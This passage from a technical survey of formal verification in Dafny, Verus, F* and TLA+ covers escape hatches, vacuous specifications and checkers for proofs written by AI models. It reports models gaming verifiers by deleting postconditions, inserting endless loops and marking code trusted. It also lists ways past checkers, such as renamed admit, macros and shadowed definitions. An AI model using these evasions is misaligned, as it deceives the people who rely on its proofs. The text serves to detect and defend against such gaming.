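| F* | `admit_smt_queries` | The solver queries it covers | No error for these queries |
| F* | `Dv` | Termination | The function's type shows the effect |

A `pragma Annotate` is unnecessary if it matches no message, or if it matches only checks that GNATprove has proved anyway. AdaCore's *Miscellaneous warnings reported by GNATprove* lists a separate warning for each case.

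### Dafny's `expect`

Dafny's `expect` is safer than `assume`, because the compiled program tests the condition that the verifier assumed. One use is to put a checked wrapper around foreign code. The manual develops such a wrapper for the external method `Random`, and with its suggested corrections the code looks like this:

```dafny
method {:extern} Random(n: nat) returns (r: int)
  requires n != 0

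method CheckedRandom(n: nat) returns (r: int)
  requires n != 0
  ensures 0 <= r < n
{
  r := Random(n);
  expect 0 <= r < n;
}
```

The contract of `Random` no longer constrains its result, so Dafny assumes nothing about it. If the foreign code returns 7 when n is 5, the program halts at the `expect` statement, and the caller never receives the 7. Every execution that continues satisfies the postcondition.

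An `expect` statement doesn't prove that the program will keep running, which may be what matters most in a flight controller. Its condition must also be one that the program can evaluate, so it cannot mention ghost variables. Dafny's experimental `--test-assumptions` option inserts run-time checks for other unverified assumptions where it can compile them.

### What programmers use them for

Strelbytska and colleagues say that escape hatches in Verus are for stating trusted facts about hardware, libraries and the environment. AdaCore's guide has a typical hardware example, a procedure that adds 1 to a clock counter. GNATprove can't rule out an overflow because nothing in the program limits how long the device stays on. The programmer therefore assumes that the counter is below its maximum, and justifies this by stating that the device never runs long enough to reach 1,000 ticks.

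For a simple run-time check, the guide recommends `pragma Annotate`, because the prover may use an assumed fact to prove other checks that nobody meant to justify. It prefers `pragma Assume` for facts about an external component, because one statement that cites the component's documentation is easier to review than justifications scattered across the program. An assumption also works better when the component changes. If a programmer assumes the exact precondition of an external call and that precondition later becomes stricter, the old assumption no longer implies it and the proof fails, whereas a justification would keep suppressing the message.

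Foreign libraries and operating-system calls need trusted contracts for the same reason. Verus' own library, `vstd`, supplies assumed specifications for much of Rust's standard library, so a program usually depends on some of them even if its author never writes `assume`. *How GUMBO Contracts are Translated to Verus Contracts*, from the documentation of HAMR, a code generator for embedded systems, lists logging helpers and the layer that calls foreign functions as typical code to mark `external_body`. It recommends testing this code, because the proof doesn't cover it.

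Sometimes the verifier could prove the code, but the programmer hasn't finished the proof. The Verus guide marks a loop that computes Fibonacci numbers as `external_body`. The code is correct, but without the attribute Verus would reject it because it has no loop invariants. In other cases the evidence comes from outside the verifier. Frama-C, a set of analysis tools for C, added an `admit` annotation in 2021 for properties that its own analysers cannot prove, such as those proved with an external tool. *Admit and check annotations in ACSL* (Maroneze, 2021) explains that programmers can now write the two halves of an `assert` separately, as `check` and `admit`.

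`assume false` has a legitimate use in finding which assertion makes a Dafny method slow to verify. The programmer puts it at the top of the method, which makes verification immediate, and then moves it down past one assertion at a time. When verification becomes slow again, the assertion just above `assume false` is probably the cause.

### A linked list in Verus

In *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026) studied how far such assumptions can be reduced in practice. They verified doubly linked lists, in which each node stores references to the nodes before and after it. Safe Rust doesn't allow two nodes to borrow each other in this way, so their main example keeps the nodes in an array and uses array indices as references. The Rust compiler accepts this but can no longer check that an index leads to the right node, so the verifier has to prove it.

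Antoneac and colleagues wrote the first version by hand, partly to learn Verus. It verified with nine `assume` statements and three axiomatic lemmas. All the assumptions concerned reachability, the property that following the links still leads to every node after an operation changes the list. Changing one link alters a single array element, but the proof has to show how this affects the whole sequence of nodes, which Verus doesn't do automatically. One of the lemmas stated without proof that deleting a node shortens the list by one. The contracts were also weak, covering little more than whether indices were in range.

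The second version had six `assume` statements and two axiomatic lemmas. It focused on one property, that following the forward links from the first node reaches the last, and following the backward links from the last node reaches the first. This was a stronger specification, but part of the reduction came from leaving out deletion and mid-list insertion, which the first version covered.

For a third version, Antoneac and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's language model, write the specification and proof for all eight public operations. The invariant had twelve parts. The number of `assume` statements fell from 75 to 11 in three steps:

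- Stating explicitly that the chain contains no cycles, and adding five lemmas, removed 17.
- Saving facts in ghost variables before the solver lost them, and strengthening the contract for allocating a node, removed 44.
- Giving the solver specific values to work with removed 3.

The last eleven all concerned the same gap between counting steps along the links and finding a position in the abstract sequence. Neither the lemmas nor Claude could close it. The first version had only nine, but the third proved a much more demanding specification.

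Antoneac and colleagues then wrote down what they had learned as a skill, a folder of instructions and examples that an AI agent can load. They ran it with several models and on three of the eleven list implementations they hope to verify:

| List implementation | Model | `assume` statements | Axioms | Lines | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Array indices | Codex 5.2 High | 46 | 0 | 612 | 10 |
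| Array indices | Claude 4.6 High | 18 | 1 | 1,122 | 20 |
| Array indices | Claude 4.8 Max | 0 | 0 | 2,259 | 50 |
| Array indices | Claude 4.8 Max | 0 | 0 | 1,539 | 40 |
| Rust standard library | Claude 4.6 High | 0 | 8 | 485 | 10 |
| Slot map | Claude 4.6 High | 0 | 8 | 762 | 10 |

Two runs with the strongest Claude model needed no assumptions, so the eleven assumptions left over from the third version did not reflect a limit of Verus. The longer of the two proofs shows that the nodes remain reachable but establishes little about their order. The shorter one has more precise postconditions because it adds a ghost sequence that records the order.

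The totals in the other rows are easy to misread. Claude 4.6 used only one axiom for the array version, but it exempted the body of `link` from proof, and most of the list operations depend on that function to connect two nodes. The standard-library version contains no `assume` statement because the agent marked every operation that touches a pointer as trusted. Antoneac and colleagues conclude that this verification cannot reveal bugs in the implementation.

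### Why a blanket ban doesn't work

A ban on escape hatches is reasonable for a self-contained exercise. The F* guide suggests one for a task where an agent must prove that reversing a list twice returns the original list. All the definitions are in the file, so the agent has no reason to assume anything.

A real system has to call code that its verifier cannot check. Without assumed contracts, a verified Rust program could not call `swap`, write to a log or use a driver written in C. Its developers could verify a replacement for `swap`, but the program eventually depends on hardware, and a proof about source code cannot establish how a sensor behaves. Banning assumed contracts would therefore exclude most working systems, or limit verification to the parts that never interact with anything else.

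Banning only `assume` would be easier to follow. But that rule would have accepted the standard-library list, which proves nothing about its own code, and rejected Claude's third version, which proves most of a demanding specification and has eleven visible gaps. A limit on the number of assumptions would favor programs that cover fewer operations, such as the second version. A workable rule for a real system has to distinguish assumptions that the system's designers chose and can defend from those that someone added because a proof failed.

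## Vacuous proofs that need no special construct

A rule about escape hatches catches only programs that contain one. A verifier can accept a program without any and still prove nothing useful about it. The fault then lies in the specification, and it takes one of three forms:

- Contradictory assumptions, which no input or no execution can satisfy. The verifier would accept any code with any postcondition, even `ensures false`.
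- An empty specification, which asks nothing of the result. The verifier would accept any code that terminates and doesn't crash.
- A wrong specification, which asks for something other than what the user wanted. The verifier rejects some code but also accepts code that gives wrong answers.

The proof is vacuous in the first two cases. A proof against a wrong specification establishes a fact about the program, but not the one the user needed.

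### Contradictory assumptions

The method below should return an integer strictly between `lo` and `hi`. Such an integer exists only if `hi` is greater than `lo + 1`, but the programmer has typed the wrong comparison sign.

```dafny
method Between(lo: int, hi: int) returns (r: int)
  requires lo < hi
  requires hi < lo + 1
  ensures lo < r < hi
{
  r := 0;
}
```

The proof obligation is

(lo < hi ∧ hi < lo + 1) ⟹ (lo < 0 ∧ 0 < hi).

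No integer lies strictly between lo and lo + 1, so the premise is false for all inputs, which makes the formula valid. Dafny accepts the method and would accept it with any other body. The verifier assumes preconditions at the start of a body, so these two lines have the same effect there as `assume false`.

A method that calls a lemma with the postcondition `false` can prove anything after the call, whereas a caller of a method with an unsatisfiable precondition, such as `Between`, must first prove that precondition, which is impossible in ordinary code. The first call from verified code therefore exposes the mistake. It stays hidden if no verified code calls the method, as in a benchmark task that consists of a single function.

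Contradictions are harder to notice when each assumption looks sensible. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) gives an example from an effort to formalize entries of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions. For an entry on the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, a translation of the formal statement back into ordinary language looked faithful to the original. A review of the proof then found that two hypotheses, one about the completeness of the list of zeros and one about their order, contradicted each other.

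### Specifications that ask for nothing

The simplest empty specification has no postcondition at all:

```dafny
method Max(s: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
{
  r := 0;
}
```

Dafny reports 0 errors, although `Max` should return the largest number in the sequence `s`. The verifier still checks the obligations that come from the code itself, such as index bounds and termination, so acceptance shows that `Max` terminates and doesn't crash, but nothing about its result.

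If a method has no postconditions, the claim that all its postconditions hold is vacuously true. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes the same defect in the automatic checks that decide whether an AI agent has finished a task. It calls a check vacuous if it passes when the work it should inspect is missing or empty, and reports 47 such checks in its own published catalogue.

A method can also have a postcondition that is always true. The next method should move `x` into the range from `lo` to `hi`, but its postcondition uses "or" instead of "and".

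```dafny
method Clamp(x: int, lo: int, hi: int) returns (r: int)
  requires lo <= hi
  ensures r >= lo || r <= hi
{
  r := hi + 1;
}
```

Any integer below `lo` is also below `hi`, so every integer satisfies one side or the other. Dafny accepts the method even though its result is always outside the range.

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2026) measured how often language models write specifications like these. It had five models write Verus contracts and proofs for 762 Rust functions. Verus accepted 7,081 of the resulting files. In 104 of them (1.5%), Verus could also prove that the precondition was never true or that the postcondition was always true, and nearly all of the 104 had an always-true postcondition. The real number may be higher, because the postcondition test ignores the precondition. It would miss `Clamp`, whose postcondition can be false when `lo` is greater than `hi`.

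Difficult proofs may lead models to write weak specifications. *TrustedCode* (2026), a study of models working with the verification platform Why3, found that a model unable to express or prove a complex postcondition fell back on the simplest one available.

### Specifications that accept wrong results

Programmers often put the meaning of a specification into a predicate, a named true-or-false function, and refer to it in the postcondition. The name may promise more than the definition contains. The code below follows an example by Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*:

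```dafny
predicate MaxCorrect(s: seq<int>, r: int)
{
  r >= 0
}

method Max(s: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(s, r)
{
  r := 0;
}
```

For the sequence [5, 3, 7], the method returns 0 and `MaxCorrect` is true. Dafny would reject a body that returned −1, so the specification isn't empty. But someone reading only the method would conclude that Dafny had proved it correct.

A subtler case turned up when Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, asked language models to write verified code for thousands of existing specifications. One Lean task was to sort a list l and remove its duplicates. Its specification required the result to be sorted and to satisfy, for every x,

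x ∈ result ⟺ (x ∈ l ∧ x occurs exactly once in result).

A model submitted a function that always returns the empty list. No x is a member of an empty list, so the left side of the equivalence is always false. No x occurs exactly once in it either, so the right side is also false and the equivalence holds. The specification was meant to require every member of l to appear exactly once, but it put "exactly once" on one side of the equivalence, where it can be false as long as the other side is false too. Lean correctly accepted the proof, because the empty list satisfies the specification as written.

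Bursuc and colleagues inspected five randomly chosen successes for each language and data source. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. In one translated task, the original declared a function for splitting text into lines but didn't define it. The translating model defined it to always return the word "dummy".

Wrong specifications were much more common than vacuous ones in Wang and colleagues' data. They tested each accepted contract on concrete inputs and outputs, and 1,672 of the 7,081 files (23.6%) failed at least one case, while 104 had vacuous contracts. In one example, a function should return the shortest list in a collection. The generated contract fixes the length of the result but doesn't require it to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], it permits the answer [9].

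These tests use the benchmark's reference contracts as the standard for correctness, but those contracts have faults too. Wang and colleagues used automatic signals to select 61 suspicious references and, after review, judged 36 of them probably defective. Twenty left out a guarantee and six were vacuous. One reference for finding the minimum of an array didn't require the result to be an element of the array. All 11 accepted contracts for that task did, so a comparison with the reference had marked them as different. After the reference was repaired, 10 of the 11 were equivalent to it.

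Before releasing a benchmark of 250 competition problems in Dafny, Breen, Letson and colleagues (*AxDafny*, 2026) used a language model to compare each specification with the original problem. The model flagged 14 specifications for correction. Mutation testing can also find weak specifications, and *MutDafny* (2025) applies it to Dafny programs.

### The "Verified but Vacuous" study

Vempaty and colleagues set out to measure how much a verifier's acceptance rate overstates what has been proved, after finding the problem in their own system, VCG. VCG uses language models to write Dafny code and then compiles it to another language. In an internal audit, about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted had no postcondition referring to the predicates in their specification file. Vempaty and colleagues caution that confirming this estimate would require the original records. They responded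 to the problem with an automatic check, the ensures-binding gate.

The gate applies to systems that keep the specification and the implementation in separate files. Let E₁ to Eₙ be a method's `ensures` clauses, Preds(S) the predicates and functions that the specification file S declares, and Ids(Eᵢ) the names that occur in clause Eᵢ. The gate accepts the method if and only if

n ≥ 1 ∧ ∃i, ∃p ∈ Preds(S) : p ∈ Ids(Eᵢ).

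At least one postcondition must mention something that the specification file defines, but the others need not. The gate checks this from the program's syntax, without calling the solver, and takes less than 10 milliseconds per component.

Vempaty and colleagues then used it on a pipeline that Li and colleagues published in 2025. In that pipeline, a model solves a programming problem in Dafny, the verifier checks the solution, and the compiler turns it into Python. Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt the pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7 and generated ten solutions for every problem in three collections. They report results at three levels: whether Dafny accepts the program, whether it has any `ensures` clause, and whether it passes the gate.

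| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions generated | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Level 1: accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Level 2: any `ensures` clause (share of accepted) | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Level 3: passes the gate (share of accepted) | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Another 3.4% had one that didn't refer to the specification file, and the remaining 1.9% passed.

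The model was never asked for postconditions. The pipeline's prompt gives it an example to imitate, a method without an `ensures` clause followed by a main program full of `expect` statements, which the verifier assumes without proof. The model copied this pattern. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the practice of reporting only an acceptance rate rather than the pipeline. Dafny did prove that these programs terminate and don't crash under those assumptions, but "99.1% verified" sounds like a much stronger result.

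On HumanEval, 92.6% of all solutions also passed the ordinary tests. Solutions with a postcondition passed less often (80.2%) than those without one (94.2%). The model may have written postconditions mainly for harder problems, so this doesn't show that writing them made the code worse. It does show that a missing postcondition is poor evidence of a bug, even though it leaves the program without a proof about its results.

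The Level 2 figures are better evidence than the Level 3 figures, because the gate tests for a naming convention. The postconditions of `Search` determine its result completely, but the method would fail the gate because they are written inline and mention no predicate. The faulty `Max` method would pass because it mentions `MaxCorrect`, and so would a method whose predicate is just `true`. Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of error and say that failing the gate doesn't by itself make a proof vacuous. They also tested only one family of models, and their comparison can't separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of problem difficulty.

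The second half of the study asks what can still go wrong when every program passes the gate. VCG now runs the gate as part of its repair loop, so all 18,008 components it delivered as verified in the study satisfy it. For two collections of Rust problems, Vempaty and colleagues selected the solutions in which every component was verified and ran them on hidden tests:

| | MBPP-Rust | VeriContest (LeetCode problems) |
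|---|---|---|
| Solutions attempted | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Fully verified | 1,080 | 1,545 |
| Fully verified but failed hidden tests | 124 (11.48%) | 229 (14.82%) |

These failures could come from a wrong specification, an error in the translation from Dafny to Rust, a mistake in the code that passes test data to the program, a faulty test, or a program that runs out of time. When Breen and colleagues compiled their verified solutions to easy and medium competition problems into Python, 89 of 127 failed the original tests. Every failure was due to the time or memory limit, which the specifications didn't mention. Vempaty and colleagues don't break down their failures by cause, so 11.48% and 14.82% are not rates of wrong specifications.

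A more direct test of a specification is to turn its postcondition into a program and check that it accepts correct outputs and rejects incorrect ones. Vempaty and colleagues ran this test, together with a comparison of preconditions, on the 1,316 VeriContest solutions that were fully verified and had passed the hidden tests. Only 535 (40.7%) passed all the checks. A program can therefore give the right answers even though its specification also allows wrong ones or covers the wrong inputs. Hidden tests miss this fault because they run the code and never evaluate the contract.

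### A protocol in which nothing happens

Specifications of whole systems can fail in another way. TLA+ is a language for modelling systems such as databases and network protocols. In a TLA+ model, the formula `Init` describes the starting state and `Next` describes the steps the system can take. The system modelled below should send a message to two computers, b and c.

```
Init == sent = {}
Next == \A n \in {"b", "c"} : sent' = sent \union {n}
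```

Here `sent'` is the value of `sent` after the step, and `\A` means "for all". The second line requires the new set to equal both {b} and {c}, which is impossible, so the system can never take this step. The author should have added both names at once, with `sent' = sent \union {"b", "c"}`.

TLA+ also allows steps in which nothing changes, so the model still has one execution, which stays in the initial state forever. A safety property, which requires that something bad never happens, holds in this model if it holds in that state.

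Strelbytska and colleagues found this error in a published model of a protocol similar to Raft, which lets a cluster of computers elect a leader. To become leader, a node first becomes a candidate and asks the others for votes. The protocol's main safety property, Agreement, is that each election term has at most one leader. Strelbytska and colleagues translated the model into Verus and asked an AI agent to prove Agreement.

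The agent first reported that the property was false, describing a ten-step execution with three nodes in which two became leaders in the same term. A second agent reviewed the steps and rejected the first one. That step starts an election by sending a message to each of the other nodes, and the model describes it with the same mistake as the small example above, so a system with three or more nodes cannot leave its initial state.

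The first agent then proved Agreement using the invariant that any candidate or leader is the only node in the cluster. This invariant holds because of a second contradiction in the model. When a node becomes a candidate, one part of the model defines the new set of messages as the old set plus a request for votes, and another part defines it as the old set minus the reply the node has just handled. These definitions can't both hold if there is another node, so no node in a cluster of two or more ever becomes a candidate. Agreement is an implication whose premise, that two nodes are leaders, is never true. *LASA* (2025), a paper on verifying computer chips, gives a textbook example of the same effect: "every request is eventually followed by a grant" holds in a system where nobody sends requests.

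The model's author had also written a liveness property requiring that some node eventually become leader. With three or more nodes, this property fails in every execution. Trying to prove it along with Agreement would expose the problem, which a proof of Agreement alone does not reveal.

Even liveness properties hold if the assumptions about the whole system contradict each other, because the system then has no executions. In 2018, a TLA+ user added an assumption that conflicted with the permitted steps, and the model checker, a tool that explores a model's states, reported no violation. In *TLC fails to invalidate temporal invariant*, Merz (2018) replied that model checking is most informative when it finds a counterexample, since a success may be vacuous.

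Strelbytska and colleagues also counted suspicious cases across 16,459 pairs of a TLA+ model and a property, calling a translation trivial or vacuous if Verus accepted it with an empty proof. A conventional program translated 6,070 pairs, of which 145 (2.4%) were trivial or vacuous. A system of language models translated 13,608 pairs that it judged provable, of which 1,235 (9.1%) were trivial or vacuous. The two groups contain different pairs, so the gap doesn't show that language models translate worse. The count also includes sound properties that the solver can prove unaided, and it misses vacuous ones that need a longer proof, such as Agreement, which Verus accepted only after the agent had supplied an invariant.

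## Finding added assumptions and altered specifications in the source

When the task is to prove that a given program meets a given specification, a submission can make the proof easier by changing the program or specification, or by adding an escape hatch. The verifier's output may not reveal either kind of change. Loughridge and colleagues show this with a binary search in Dafny. With the right loop invariants, the verifier reports "3 verified, 0 errors". It reports the same if a model leaves out the invariants and puts `assume false` at the top of the method, or marks the method `{:verify false}`. A checker has to read the source to find such changes, preferably next to the original task.

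### Searching the text

The quickest check is a text search for forbidden phrases. To enforce DafnyBench's rule, it would look for `assume false` and `{:verify false}`. Such a search makes mistakes in both directions. Dafny can prove the following method, but the search would reject it because of the comment:

```dafny
method UpperBound(a: int, b: int) returns (r: int)
  ensures r >= a
  ensures r >= b
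{
  // Each branch is easy to prove, so no need to assume false.
  if a > b { r := a; } else { r := b; }
}
```

The task itself can also cause a false alarm. Bursuc and colleagues distribute their benchmark tasks with some `assume false` statements, or `sorry` in Lean, already in the code.

A search for `assume false` misses `assume {:axiom} false`, because the attribute separates the two words. It also misses a statement that assumes the goal itself. Searching for `assume` alone would catch both, along with the other uses allowed by the grammar in Dafny's manual. The word can appear in two kinds of assignment, and a whole `assume` statement can appear inside an expression. But the broader search also flags every harmless use of the word, and it still misses a lemma without a body, because no keyword marks the omission.

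### Checking the parsed program

A parser turns the program into a syntax tree, in which every declaration, statement and expression is a node. A checker that searches this tree for escape hatches ignores comments and can recognize a lemma that has a contract but no body. The added-construct check compares the submission's tree with the task's and rejects only the escape hatches that are missing from the task, so the task author's own assumptions are allowed.

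*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (Di, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used such a check while generating 6.9 million verified Rust programs as training data. The check compares the program the model received with the one it returned, and discards the result if the model added any `assume`, `admit`, `assert(false)`, `external_body` or `axiom`.

A check for added assumptions misses any that were already in the original file. If a task has `assume false` where the solution should go, a model can return the file unchanged, and it will verify with nothing added. The checker must therefore remove such placeholders from the original before comparing, or the task must use a placeholder that fails verification. Strelbytska and colleagues chose the second option. Their tasks end in an empty proof function, and they kept only tasks for which Verus reports exactly one error, so an unchanged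 file never passes.

A reliable check matches each assumption with its counterpart in the original source, including its condition and position. Counting escape hatches is not enough, because a model could delete a true assumption about a library and add a false one elsewhere without changing the total.

Checking the syntax tree can also miss escape hatches that a text search would find. A program can import `admit` under another name, and calls to it then look like calls to an ordinary function. A program can also hide `assume` inside a macro, a definition that the compiler expands into other code. Until then, the macro's body is an unparsed sequence of symbols. A text search would find `admit` in the import and `assume` in the macro's definition. Strelbytska and colleagues extended their check to cover both cases. A more general solution is to resolve all names and expand all macros first,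 so that the checker examines the same program as the verifier.

### Comparing specifications

A check for added constructs cannot detect a deletion. Di and colleagues found that their models cheated most often by changing the specification. In one task, the model had to prove that a set containing exactly the natural numbers below some bound is finite and that its size equals the bound. The model deleted the word `ensures`, which turned both conclusions into preconditions and left nothing to prove.

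Specification comparison detects such changes. For a method like `Search`, it takes five steps:

1. Parse the task and the submission.
2. Set the contracts aside, and remove the proof annotations from both programs, including loop invariants, termination measures, assertions and lemma calls.
3. Compare the signatures and the executable code that remains. For `Search`, this code is the two assignments and the loop with its condition.
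4. Compare the preconditions and postconditions.
5. Compare the definitions of all predicates and functions that the contracts use.

Yang et al. (2024), in *AutoVerus*, built a tool called lynette for a system in which language models add proofs to Rust programs. Lynette parses the original program and the model's version with Verus's own parser, erases the ghost code from both, and checks that the remaining Rust code is the same. It then compares the contracts and searches for `assume` and `admit`.

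AutoVerus runs lynette on the model's proposals before ranking them. It initially requests five candidates and ranks them by how many functions Verus verifies, so without the filter, a candidate that assumed what it should prove could easily come first. In the main experiment, with GPT-4o on 150 tasks, lynette rejected 326 of 2,637 candidates (12.4%). This count includes every change to the code or specification, so some rejected candidates may have contained only copying errors, and some might have failed verification anyway.

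Di and colleagues compare specifications by computing a fingerprint of each one, using the hash function MD5. For a node in the syntax tree, the fingerprint H is

H(leaf) = md5(text of the leaf)

H(node) = md5(type of the node) | H(child 1) | … | H(child n).

For each function in the original program, the checker looks for a function with the same name in the output. It rejects the output if any of these functions is missing or has a specification with a different fingerprint. It allows new functions because a proof may need extra lemmas. Line breaks and indentation don't affect the result because they are not part of the tree.

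The vertical bar in the formula has to mean joining the hashes end to end. In many programming languages it means bitwise "or", which ignores order. With that operation, `lo < hi` and `hi < lo` would have the same fingerprint, and a model could reverse an inequality without being detected.

The comparison is stricter than necessary because it treats `lo < hi` and `hi > lo` as different. This does little harm, since a model that only has to write a proof has no reason to rephrase the contract. A more serious problem is that the published algorithm compares only the specifications attached to functions. If a postcondition requires `MaxCorrect(s, r)` and the model changes the definition of `MaxCorrect` to `true`, the postcondition's fingerprint stays the same. The model could also replace the executable code with something easier to prove. That may be acceptable for training data, because a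 different program that meets the specification is still a valid example, but it defeats the purpose if the task is to verify existing code.

The four systems check different things:

| System | What must stay the same | What the submission may not contain |
|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench (Loughridge and colleagues) | Preconditions and postconditions | `assume false`, `{:verify false}` |
| AutoVerus (Yang et al.) | Executable code, preconditions and postconditions | `assume`, `admit` |
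| VeruSyn (Di and colleagues) | The specification of each function | New uses of `assume`, `admit`, `assert(false)`, `external_body` or `axiom` |
| TLA-Verus (Strelbytska and colleagues) | Signatures, contracts, definitions used in specifications, and executable code | New escape hatches such as `assume`, `admit`, `external_body` or `axiom`, including renamed ones |

All these comparisons need a trustworthy original specification in the same language as the submission. If the original is faulty, like the one that an empty list satisfied, a submission that matches it has the same fault. For their evaluation, Strelbytska and colleagues selected 40 TLA+ problems that both a conventional program and a language model had translated into Verus. Comparing syntax trees across the two languages would have been useless, so they checked that the translations kept the TLA+ source's assumptions and stated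 the same property. In one pair, the two translations made opposite claims about a deliberately faulty model.

### Two checks and a merge gate

In TLA-Verus, every proof must pass two automatic checks. The first uses lynette to confirm that the task is unchanged. The AI agent may add lemmas and definitions but may not delete anything. This check ignores the bodies of proofs so that the agent can prove a lemma in any way. The second, the added-construct check, looks for new escape hatches everywhere, including inside proofs.

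Neither the comparison with the original task nor the check for added constructs is sufficient alone. A new lemma marked `external_body` leaves the original task intact, so the comparison accepts it and the added-construct check rejects it. Deleting a postcondition adds no escape hatch, so only the comparison detects it.

An AI agent that works on its own often has administrator rights on its machine, so it could skip the checks and enter its own proof in the project as accepted. Strelbytska and colleagues prevent this with a merge gate, which separates writing a proof from approving it. One AI agent, the prover, submits its proof to a development branch of a code repository. A second agent, the reviewer, reads the proof with no memory of the prover's work. A set of ordinary programs, the gatekeeper, runs the checks, and only the gatekeeper can move work to the main branch.

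The latest version must first have passed both the automatic checks and the review. It must also never have been rejected, so the prover cannot keep requesting reviews of the same version until one succeeds. But even a trivial edit creates a new version, which the prover can submit again.

The prover, the reviewer and the gatekeeper run under separate user accounts. The prover cannot open the repository's files directly and can reach the gatekeeper only through eight permitted commands. The gatekeeper signs every verdict with a key that the prover cannot read. Each entry in the gatekeeper's log contains a hash of the previous one, so deleting an entry breaks the chain of hashes. The prover can read this log but not change it.

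The gate guarantees that the checks ran, but not that they are complete. If the list of escape hatches is incomplete and the reviewer misses the problem, the flawed proof reaches the main branch with a valid signature.

### What the verifiers report themselves

A checker can also use the verifiers' own reports, so its author doesn't have to write another parser. The `dafny audit` command finds most of Dafny's escape hatches, but it examines one program at a time and can't separate new findings from those already in the task. To find the additions, a checker has to audit the original program too and compare the reports. It would still miss a deleted postcondition, because the deletion removes a claim to verify without adding an assumption that the audit would list.

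The audit also has to cover the right files, and the verifier has to run with the right options. Dafny skips included files by default, and its *User's Guide* warns that an error in one of them can hide an error in a file that Dafny does check. The option `--verify-included-files` makes Dafny verify included files too. Options can also come from a project file, which can inherit them from another project file. Anyone who runs Dafny with a submitted project file therefore uses the submitter's settings. Command-line options take precedence, so a careful checker sets the important ones there or supplies its own project file.

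Debian's manual page for Dafny 2.3.0, an older version, lists the option `/noCheating:1`, which made the verifier treat every assumption as an assertion. This is more precise than banning assumptions, because it accepts those the verifier can prove, which do no harm. But it would reject a true assumption about hardware, since nothing in the program proves it. It also could not check foreign code, which has no body for Dafny to verify.

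Verus has a `--no-cheating` mode that flags `assume` statements. The mode is easy to overlook because the command-line chapter of the Verus guide covers only an unrelated option, `--record`. Anyone who relies on `--no-cheating` should test whether it also rejects other constructs that matter for the task, such as assumed contracts for library functions.

F*'s `--report_assumes error` doesn't compare the program with the original either. The F* guide therefore adds an audit with three questions, using the example of reversing a list:

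- Has the agent changed any of the given definitions or signatures?
- Did it run F* with the required options?
- Does the definition of reversal mean what it should? For instance, can F* prove that reversing [1; 2; 3] gives [3; 2; 1]?

The second question is necessary only if the agent's own run counts as evidence. Having the checker rerun F* with its own options is safer. The checker must also inspect the options set in the source file, since these can include `admit_smt_queries`.

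### Gaps in a list of forbidden constructs

A check for added constructs misses any that its author forgot to list. The list that Di and colleagues use has five constructs. It omits `external` and `external_fn_specification`, which the Verus documentation on trusted components also names, and `assume_specification`, which a newer part of the guide describes. Because `external_fn_specification` gives an unchecked contract to an existing function, a checker that followed the list literally would accept a false contract for a library function.

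The same list is too strict about `assert(false)`, which adds no assumption. Verus must prove it, and can do so only where the facts already contradict each other. This may point to a hidden contradiction in the specification, but `assert(false)` is also a normal way to end a proof by contradiction.

A model can sometimes get a program past the verifier without using a forbidden construct. Di and colleagues asked a model to prove a function that computes the running maximum of a list. The model inserted an endless loop just before the function returned its result. No execution got past the loop, so Verus accepted the postconditions. A list of assumptions would not include the loop, because it is not an assumption.

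Verus itself solved this problem by requiring a termination measure for every loop. But the attribute `exec_allows_no_decreases_clause` removes this requirement, so it belongs on the forbidden list for any task where the program must terminate. Language changes like this also make forbidden lists outdated. The Verus release that introduced the requirement in autumn 2025 moved built-in definitions to a different namespace, so a checker that looked for their full names would have needed an update too.

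Other evasions change what a contract means without changing its text. One example is the weakened definition of `MaxCorrect`. Another is a local definition that shadows an imported one with the same name, in a language where local definitions take precedence. The contract then looks the same in both syntax trees but refers to a different function. To detect this, a checker must compare what each name refers to as well as its spelling.

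### Allowlists and fixed slots

An allowlist instead names the permitted constructs and rejects all others. Specification comparison already works this way. When lynette compares a submission with its task, it permits new lemmas and definitions and rejects every other difference outside the proofs, including kinds of change that nobody anticipated. A checker could apply the same rule inside proofs, for example by allowing only assertions, invariants, termination measures and calls to proved lemmas.

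Omissions from an allowlist are easier to notice than omissions from a forbidden list. If an allowlist omits a harmless construct, the checker rejects a good proof and someone is likely to complain, whereas a forbidden list that omits a dangerous construct lets the checker accept a bad proof, possibly without anyone noticing.

However, the allowlist has to be fairly long. When AutoVerus gets stuck, it adds the attribute `loop_isolation(false)`, which lets Verus use facts from outside a loop in the proofs inside it. The attribute introduces no assumptions, and in five tasks adding it was enough to complete the proof. An allowlist without it would have rejected those five proofs.

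Small examples are also a poor guide to what an allowlist should contain. Di and colleagues chose 20 features from the Verus tutorial and counted how often programs use them. In two earlier training sets of small programs, only four features in one set and five in the other appeared in more than 0.5% of programs. Proofs about real systems used 16. An allowlist based on the small programs would block many legitimate proofs. Proof assistants can instead trace which axioms a finished proof uses, a check that depends less on syntax.

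Some tasks can use a fixed slot for the model to fill, so the checker doesn't have to compare specifications. Strelbytska and colleagues evaluate models this way. Each task file contains the definitions, the theorem and an empty proof function, and the model returns only the body of that function. Their program inserts the body into the original file and runs Verus, so the model can't edit the theorem. Returning only the body also saves money, because the files average about 50,000 characters and the model doesn't have to repeat them.

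A slot restricts where the model can write, but the model can still put escape hatches there, so Strelbytska and colleagues check accepted files for them. The program that fills the slot must also check that the answer is a single function body. Otherwise, an answer could end the function early and add its own declarations.

Not every task has a suitable slot. A long proof may need many new lemmas, so the prover in TLA-Verus can add files, and the merge gate compares the result with the task. In DafnyBench, the model has to restore missing assertions and loop invariants, and Loughridge and colleagues deliberately don't mark where they were. Loop invariants belong inside executable code, so the model has to return the whole program, and only a comparison with the original can show that the rest is unchanged.

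## Using the solver to detect vacuous proofs

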